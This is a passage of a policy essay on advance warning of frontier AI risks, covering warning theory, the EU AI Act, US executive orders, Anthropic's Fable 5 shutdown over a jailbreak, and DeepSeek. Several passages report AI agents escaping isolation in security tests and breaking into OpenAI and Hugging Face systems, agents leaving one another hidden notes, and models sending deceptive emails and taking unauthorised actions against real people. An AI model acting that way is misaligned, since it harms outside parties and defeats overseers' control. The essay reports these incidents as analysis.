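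The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued for careful disclosure and warned against assuming that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another group can find the same weaknesses, a pause at two American companies would delay work on replacements without reliably delaying an attack.

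## Whether governments act on warnings

The fifth premise of the argument for advance notice is that officials would act on a warning. A warning about a weak cipher or a powerful model protects people only if someone with authority acts on it. Scholars have studied for decades how officials respond to warnings in wars and natural disasters, and their explanations lead to different expectations about AI.

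### Signals, noise and disbelief

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941 in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for months. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, as quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*. She explained the surprise by distinguishing signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger number of reports that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. The signals were easy to pick out afterwards, but before the attack many of the same messages fitted an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union just as well.

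Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Army's commander in Hawaii received a warning that fighting might start at any moment. To guard against sabotage, he parked his aircraft close together, which also made them easier to bomb.

If Wohlstetter's explanation holds for AI, investigators will usually find that officials had the relevant information, and vague notices will achieve little. By early 2026 officials were receiving test results, company marketing and forecasts of both catastrophe and stagnation. A notice that includes a working attack on a named operating system would stand out from these, but a promise of a much stronger model would not. Requiring every developer to send frequent notices could even make things worse by giving officials more to sort through.

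The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of warning come mainly from leaders' psychology, and much less from analysts who miss the evidence. Leaders "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", he wrote. In *Surprise Attack*, he found missed chances to respond to unmistakable warnings before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He also doubted the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case, because he thought they either take more time than leaders have or create new problems.

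On Betts's account, a minister who thinks AI progress has stalled will discount even a precise warning, including one sent three months earlier. A demonstration might persuade her, especially if it comes from someone she trusts. Wohlstetter's explanation suggests improving the message, while Betts's suggests choosing carefully who hears it and how. Both scholars studied mainly attacks that succeeded, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often leaders heed a warning in time.

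### What voters reward

A leader who believes a warning may still gain little by preparing. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) tested this with data on 3,141 American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending over the previous three years, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning.

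Their statistical model allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election. It also took account of disaster damage and the party's previous vote. Because spending varied enormously, they used the logarithm of dollars per person plus one. Each unit of that measure for relief went with 0.454 percentage points more of the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore gained the president's party

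0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points

in that county. By their estimate, about $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Voters also responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, and not to shared benefits such as clearing debris.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1. The $15 figure is an average over past projects, and they caution that the next project might prevent less damage per dollar.

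For AI, this would mean that officials who believe a warning still spend too little on training staff or repairing old systems, then act quickly once the public can see the harm. They have even less incentive to prepare when the warning is confidential, because voters cannot reward preparation for something they have not heard of.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about disaster prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities supported spending more on prevention and preferred it to relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Support held up when respondents had to accept higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention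 and that politicians underestimate its popularity.

The two findings are compatible because survey respondents are told what a candidate did about floods, while real voters seldom find out. An official who prepared for an AI risk might therefore win votes by publicising the work, if the developer's confidentiality terms allowed it.

### Inaction, delay and overreaction

Governments can also fail in different ways after receiving a warning. Ikani, in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings succeed by degrees, on a range from full success to complete failure. For AI policy, it helps to separate three kinds of failure:

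- Inaction: officials could have taken a worthwhile measure and took none.
- Delay: they took it later than they could have.
- Overreaction: they imposed costs that the evidence at the time did not justify.

Earlier notice is most useful for reducing delay. It does little to prevent inaction if officials do not believe the warning or see no benefit in acting. It may prevent overreaction by giving officials time to test a model calmly, but only if they have an agreed way to judge the results.

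### The known gap in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. A system that screened job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model, which other companies can build into thousands of products, did not fit this scheme. During the public consultation in August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, and others pointed out this gap. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), by the institute's head of European policy and research, traces what happened next.

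The Council, in which national governments negotiate EU laws, has a presidency that passes to a different country every six months.

| Date | Step on general-purpose AI | Time since the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency suggests that it may need separate treatment | 3 months |
| First half of 2022 | French presidency advances a proposal for separate rules | 5 to 10 months |
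| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 15 months |
| December 2022 | Council agrees that providers should have some duties | 16 months |
| June 2023 | Parliament proposes a tiered regime for foundation models | 22 months |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach agreement | 28 months |
| August 2025 | Duties begin to apply | 4 years |
| August 2026 | Commission gains powers to enforce them | 5 years |

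The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's launch, following months of drafting, so ChatGPT can hardly have shaped it. Governments agreed in principle that providers should have duties but left the Commission to set the details in a later act. That fits the recollection of Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. He told Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that in autumn 2022 the Council still thought it was too early to regulate models like ChatGPT.

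In March 2023, *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence*, an Agence France-Presse report carried by Firstpost, described the EU as having to go "back to the drawing board". Tudorache and his fellow negotiator Brando Benifei had just shown colleagues a plan for more duties on general-purpose AI. Parliament had hoped to settle its text that month but took until June.

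The final agreement was much more detailed than the Council's position. A provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Open-source providers have only the copyright and training-data duties, unless their model poses a "systemic risk". Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, protect their models against hackers and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Commission can order a model off the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

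Critics say that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators and made their draft law unworkable. Uuk replies that the gap in the law was already known and that ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore. He has an interest in this account, since his institute gave the warning and he helped shape the rules. But other evidence supports his claim that the gap was known. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Agence France-Presse that when work on the Act began, his organisation had recommended that it cover systems with a range of uses. In April 2022, two parliamentary committees had also proposed treating some text generators as high-risk.

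The critics also exaggerate the damage, because the AI Act was still a draft when ChatGPT was released. Rules for general-purpose AI could not have applied before the rest of the Act, and Parliament's text was about three months late. ChatGPT mainly affected how demanding the rules became. After 15 months of warnings, governments had agreed to impose duties but postponed deciding what those duties would require. A year of public excitement and alarm then produced a full set of tiered rules. Parliament might have pushed for strong rules without ChatGPT, but governments would have seen less need for them.

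Wohlstetter's explanation does not fit this case well, because the Slovenian presidency noticed the signal within three months. Betts's explanation fits better, since governments heard the warning but thought it premature. ChatGPT also gave elected politicians a visible reason to act. A private letter from OpenAI in October 2022 would have repeated much of what governments had already heard, without any of the public pressure that ChatGPT created.

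### Washington after Mythos Preview

Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Dean Ball, who co-authored the White House's AI Action Plan and had since left the administration, told The Hill that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". He said people there were realising that AI progress had not levelled off as some officials had predicted the previous summer. Officials who expected a plateau had a reason to discount the published warnings about AI and hacking, as Betts would expect. Ball favours a period of government testing before release, so he had a reason to stress the lack of preparation. Still, the White House was assembling a response across several agencies within days of learning about the model, which suggests it had no plan ready.

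Officials at first considered strong measures. Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council raised the idea of approving AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. By May the administration had drafted a much milder order, most of which concerned the government's own cyber defences. Under the part on new models, agencies would design a voluntary review with up to 90 days of early access.

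On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to the signing of an order the next day. It cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly raised an industry concern that voluntary review could become licensing and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

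There were reasonable objections to the draft. A company that took part would launch later than one that did not, and the government's testing centre, CAISI, might not have had enough staff to review every model. Leading labs were each releasing a model about every 49 days, so a 90-day review would usually have left each lab with two models in the queue. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged these kinds of drawbacks but thought the draft was worth them. On 26 May they warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when an AI-based cyber threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

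Senior aides revived the order within days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives most of the credit to Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, with help from Bessent at the Treasury and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Trump signed it on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) reports that the text was nearly identical to the leaked draft.

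The cancellation itself therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks, but a longer delay came before it. The order directed agencies to strengthen federal networks, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Most of these measures would have been useful without Mythos Preview, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast in January 2024, more than two years earlier, that AI-assisted attacks would increase.

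### The 30-day window

The main change from the draft was a shorter early-access period. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the maximum fell from 90 days to 30, and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

Under the order that the White House published, the government's early-access period ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. WIRED reported instead that the government would get models 30 days before their public release. If a company gave agencies a model on 1 March, its partners on 20 March and the public on 1 May, the early-access period would last 19 days, although the agencies would get the model 61 days before the public.

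Thirty days is also a maximum, and the arrangement is voluntary, so a company can give the government one day or none without violating the order. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, since most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. The US government knew about both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Anthropic also maintains the government explicitly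 approved the launch.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed how the discovery reached the government. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, not just Anthropic's.

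On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required government approval before Anthropic made either model available to anyone abroad or any foreign national in the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone, three days after the launch.

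Administration officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first dismissed the Amazon report and refused to do anything. A source close to the company denied Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

The government and Anthropic had already disagreed over who could use the earlier model, Mythos Preview. The government had approved a list of 111 additional organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic ended a global telecoms company's access at the government's request, but officials had begun to threaten export controls. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite,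 the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor, known flaws. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said the government had presented its evidence only verbally. Anthropic also warned that almost all launches would stop if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak.

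Anthropic has published the stronger case in the technical dispute. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and at least eight other models, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. But it also reports that researchers at CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's own department, tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

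The complaint that Anthropic failed to "honor" the order of 2 June is weak. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so the company had no procedure to follow on 9 June. The order also states that its section on new models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick used export law to impose something close to a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for AI systems open to the public.

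The directive looks like an overreaction, although officials had good reason to investigate. They knew less on 12 June than at the end of the month, and a serious jailbreak of a model this good at hacking could have done great harm. But they had other options, such as asking CAISI to repeat the test over the weekend while Anthropic blocked the technique. Instead, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product, and organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost a defensive tool. Sources told Axios that the government was struggling to keep up with the technology and had hastily used a broad measure when it needed a precise one.

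More notice of the model's abilities would probably not have prevented the shutdown, because officials had already tested it. They lacked an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was, and they did not trust Anthropic enough to accept its answer. The episode also matches part of the forecast Frazier and Rozenshtein made 17 days before the directive. When the directive came, Trump had signed the order they wanted, but agencies had not yet built the process it called for.

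### How access came back

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks ended without a deal two days later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

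Anthropic made a small technical repair, training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic made larger concessions on its dealings with the government. It promised officials expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not risk the government switching off its products again. The shutdown therefore led Anthropic to promise the government more advance notice, partly because it feared another shutdown.

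Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreaks. In its draft, a jailbreak scores higher if it

- takes an attacker further beyond what existing tools can do,
- works for more kinds of attack,
- needs less effort to turn into a real attack, and
- is easier to find or obtain.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first point, because widely available models could produce the same results. An agreed scale would have given Bessent and Lutnick something to check before they set a 90-minute deadline, though it would not have removed the distrust on either side.

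### From GPT-5.6 to the September accord

While Fable was still offline, officials handled OpenAI's next model differently. On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came from talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House science office.

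Because officials intervened before GPT-5.6's launch, they could ask for a gradual release, which disrupts customers far less than a recall. The comparison with Fable gives some support to the argument for advance notice, because the same administration had the same worry about both models in the same month. But officials had seen Fable before its launch too, and OpenAI may have had an easier time because it got on better with the White House. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Altman sat beside Trump while Amodei sat across the room. The gradual release also let officials decide who could buy a commercial product, three weeks after an order that disclaimed any power to require permits.

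The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the administration finalised it that month, roughly on time. Axios reported that the White House does not plan to publish it. In September Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. He called the review "productive" and stressed that it was voluntary, "But we of course did it." Neither side has said what the officials found or whether they asked for changes. The review is evidence that the government now receives notice of such models, but it does not show that the government prepares for them any better.

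On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

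The accord came almost six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is fast compared with the EU's five years from consultation to enforcement, but the American measures are easier to undo because they depend on presidential orders and the companies' consent. A later president could drop them, as Trump did with his predecessor's order on AI and DNA screening.

Only Congress could make federal AI measures last. Altman told Axios that after testifying in 2023 he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework for advanced AI, but it had not. He blamed the speed of the technology and lawmakers' fear of slowing innovation. CSIS notes that in polls Americans overwhelmingly want the federal government to regulate AI, even if that slows progress, so a lack of public support is not a good explanation. This fits the view of Gilens and colleagues that the public supports precautions more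 than politicians act on them, although polls cannot show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

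## Objections to relying on private notice

By September 2026 the leading American developers were showing the government their most capable models before launch. Some critics of this arrangement would rather companies released models to everyone sooner. Others doubt the companies' warnings, distrust the officials who receive them, or worry more about developers who tell the government nothing.

### Public release as a warning

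Sam Altman defended OpenAI's "iterative deployment" in his May 2023 Senate testimony. This is its practice of releasing gradually improving models and learning from how people use each one. Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus report in *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’* that he argued putting "relatively weak" and "deeply imperfect" systems into the world helps uncover their risks and gives institutions time to understand them. The argument depends on widespread use revealing effects that testers would miss, and on the early models being too weak to do much damage in the meantime.

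There is a lot of support for the objection that public use reveals things private notice can't. OpenAI could not have told ministries how many people would use ChatGPT, because its own staff guessed far too low. New York's school officials changed their minds about chatbots partly because teachers had tried them in class. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, although officials and private testers had already spent weeks trying to break them.

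AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in the summer of 2026 by a member of the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gives a different reason for early release. A company first uses a new model internally, including to develop its successor. If the model has harmful goals or serves only a few people's interests, it could pass that on to the successor before any outsider has seen either model. Delaying the public launch does not prevent this, and it widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about, so society has less chance to react. The post advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

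On this view, briefing a few officials is a poor substitute for a public launch. In the "AI 2027" scenario, only the leading company and some senior officials see the fastest advances, and nobody responds effectively. The scenario is fiction, so it illustrates the worry but is not evidence for it. The post also argues that sharing a model with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, misses most of the benefits of a full release. It tentatively suggests that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

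An incident in July 2026 supports the concern about internal use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal security test, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the agents' behaviour to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes. But the incident also counts against relying on launches for warning, because the model harmed an outside company before the public could try it.

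The main reply to both arguments is that a company cannot fully undo a release that leads to severe misuse. It can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot take back published weights, a stolen file or an exploit already written. Altman's description of the technology as "relatively weak" was reasonable in 2023, but it no longer fits models that can break into well-known software.

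AI Futures Notes partly accepts this reply. It grants that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It calls the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, and argues that delay is likely to be harmful in the long run because the worst misuse may come from technologies that future superintelligent systems develop. Society's ability to cope with those would depend more on how well it had handled the rise of AI in general than on specific defences against hacking or biological attacks. The post's advice on Mythos depends on the judgement that models at that level pose little risk of catastrophe, so a reader who thought the biological risk was much higher could accept the rest of the reasoning and still want a delay.

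OpenAI has also moved somewhat from its 2023 position. In its 2026 paper, it calls for governments to strengthen testing before release, and for defenders to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. It still objects to government control over who gets a model. When it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, it said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

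Officials who see a model early may ask the company to hold it back. Notice need not cause a delay, since a company can brief officials while it finishes its own tests, but the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which Altman called "bad news", lasted about two weeks. A delay of that length is worth accepting for hacking and biology risks if defenders use the time. It would achieve much less for a classroom chatbot, because schools learn mainly from teachers and pupils who use it, and they can change a homework policy that turns out badly.

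### Warnings that sound like marketing

A company that says its model is dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Officials know this, so they may discount even a true warning.

The best-known early example is GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

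The GPT-2 warning may not have been a false alarm, since OpenAI had said only that harm was possible and had described the staged release as an experiment in how to publish such models. A precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes. But an official who remembered only that a company had once withheld a harmless text generator would have had some reason to doubt the company's next warning.

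By 2025 the companies also wanted more from Washington. In late January OpenAI previewed its technology near the Capitol for policy experts and officials, including Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, while it was seeking federal contracts and political support. Oren Cass, the chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, called the preview "wholly unimpressive" and wrote that other labs seemed to have already shown the same technology. He may well have been right, but when a preview is also a lobbying event, guests have trouble telling when the company has something they need to prepare for.

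When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that whenever the company scares people, one has to ask whether it is "part of their Chicken Little routine" (quoted by Boak and O'Brien). In this case he thought the danger was "more on the real side", because models that write better code should also be better at finding and combining flaws. His reaction shows that a sceptic can accept a warning from a company he distrusts if he has his own reasons to believe it.

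A simple calculation shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose that one new model in ten calls for an urgent response, and that a company warns officials about 90 per cent of those models. It also warns about a share *f* of the harmless ones. The chance that a given warning is correct is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *f*) = 0.1 / (0.1 + *f*)

Officials cannot observe *f* directly, so they estimate it from the company's record, and each false alarm raises their estimate. Suppose an independent body tests every model the company warns about, and that it correctly flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

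| Share of harmless models the company warns about | Chance of real danger after a warning | Chance after a warning and a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 17 per cent | 64 per cent |

If preparing costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of damage from a dangerous model, officials should prepare whenever the chance of danger is above 20 per cent. They should therefore act on a warning from a company with a 30 per cent false-alarm rate. If a second company catches the same share of dangerous models but has a 50 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of danger after its warning is only 17 per cent, so officials should not act on the warning alone. A positive test would make that warning worth acting on. A negative test would cut the chance of danger to about 2 per cent, which would save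 officials the cost of preparing for most false alarms.

An outside test adds much to a company's warning only if its mistakes are independent of the company's. A tester who relies on the company's results, or who gets only three days with the model, will tend to repeat the company's errors. The UK's AI Security Institute was in a better position with Mythos Preview because it ran its own simulated attacks. Its finding that the model was a "step up" gave people who distrusted Anthropic a separate reason to take the warning seriously.

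People outside the federal government also need to see assessment results. Days after President Trump signed the June 2026 order on frontier models, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Federal officials can still use CAISI's findings to check a company's claims, but state and foreign governments cannot.

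Testing carries risks of its own. Nolan reports that during the UK institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring, which should make the tests safer but may make them slower to set up.

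### Secret rules and chosen partners

Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and private notice lets a government influence who gets it. If the rules for granting access are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials choose partners for good reasons or to reward friends. The American framework for reviewing models before release has made this a practical dispute.

On 4 August 2026 the White House went through the framework with staff from leading AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that uninvited companies still did not know what the framework contained. The executive order had classified the technical benchmarks but not the framework itself. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes one official as saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

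Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms and names of the participants, the legal basis and the criteria for access, but expressly not for the classified benchmarks. It argues in its complaint that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company that officials exclude cannot find out why. It adds that researchers working on safeguards after the Hugging Face incident could not know whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure.

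In September the two sides reached an agreement, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October, which withheld all 60 pages that officials had found:

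- a seven-page framework dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cited as the record on legal authority
- 46 pages of messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release

The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited commercial confidentiality, because officials had compiled the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists.

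Some of the reasons for secrecy are strong. A published test could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and could show attackers which skills the government fears most. A list of organisations with early access would show foreign spies where to look for the model. Companies might also share less if competitors could read what they shared.

The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. Officials said in August that it was not classified, but in October they relied partly on an exemption for classified information. They may have classified some of it in the meantime but have not publicly explained the change. De Mooy, who accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, points out that export-control rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. A company can look up whether its encryption product or computer chip needs a licence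 without learning how the government assesses it. She proposes public criteria for choosing partners, written reasons for decisions, a right of appeal, and release by default when the review period ends.

Without rules like these, officials could easily hide favouritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a president gives his own party early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the other party. In the second, he holds back one company's model but lets a competitor in which his family has invested go ahead. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, concedes that the restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Nobody has shown that officials chose partners corruptly, but officials are withholding the records that would help settle the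 question.

The complaint also has support on the right. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers told her they feared that customers would prefer models with apparent government approval. A review that only large companies understand could help them keep their lead, even if nobody intends to favour them.

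Early access might also never become general access. Just Security notes that the order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else, so the government and a few partners could in theory keep it to themselves indefinitely. This is unlikely for most models, since developers need paying customers, but more plausible for a model with exceptional military value.

Allied governments face a similar uncertainty. Britain got early access to Mythos Preview while the European Commission got only meetings, and the new framework may not make access more even. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unresolved in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

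Most of these problems come from how the United States has organised private notice, and it could correct them without giving up confidential testing. For example, officials could publish the criteria now and name the partners once a model is on general sale. Some of the messages they are withholding probably concern GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to everyone in July. The companies might still object to revealing their customers, but a spy could no longer use the list of partners to find an unreleased model.

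### Developers who give no notice

Private notice depends on a developer's cooperation, which a foreign competitor may have no reason to give. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the American framework also leaves out open-weight models. Many of the best open models are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A former White House adviser told Axios that the framework might help Chinese developers, because they avoid the review that American companies face.

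The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how such a surprise can happen when it launched R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then the leading model of this kind, at a much lower price. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called the launch a "wake-up call" for American industry.

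DeepSeek had no agreement to warn the US government, and American developers could not have announced its plans. But the company had already published most of what an analyst would have needed.

| Date | What DeepSeek had made public | Time before R1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A paper on the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1 | 11 months |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, a cheap model that helped set off a price war in China | 8 months |
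| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, an early reasoning model that people could try online | 61 days |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, with its weights and a technical report | 25 days |

In the February paper's method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same question, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. This needs less computing power than a common alternative, which trains a second large model to estimate how good each answer will be. The paper showed that DeepSeek was working on an efficient way to improve mathematical reasoning, though it did not prove that the company would catch up with OpenAI.

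The November preview was a much clearer sign. DeepSeek reported that it solved 52.5 per cent of problems on a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 44.6 per cent for o1-preview, which OpenAI had launched in September. An official could have tried the preview on new problems to check whether the claim was plausible. The V3 report then put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. By the end of December, anyone following DeepSeek could see that it had a strong base model, low costs and a working method for adding reasoning.

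Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek's V3 was a more important innovation than its later model, R1, and should have attracted attention a month earlier, as it had at Anthropic. He was writing after the event and wanted to defend American restrictions on chip sales, so his account is not neutral, but the dates of DeepSeek's publications support it. R1 surprised investors and politicians mainly by its origin and price, because OpenAI had already shown the public what a reasoning model could do.

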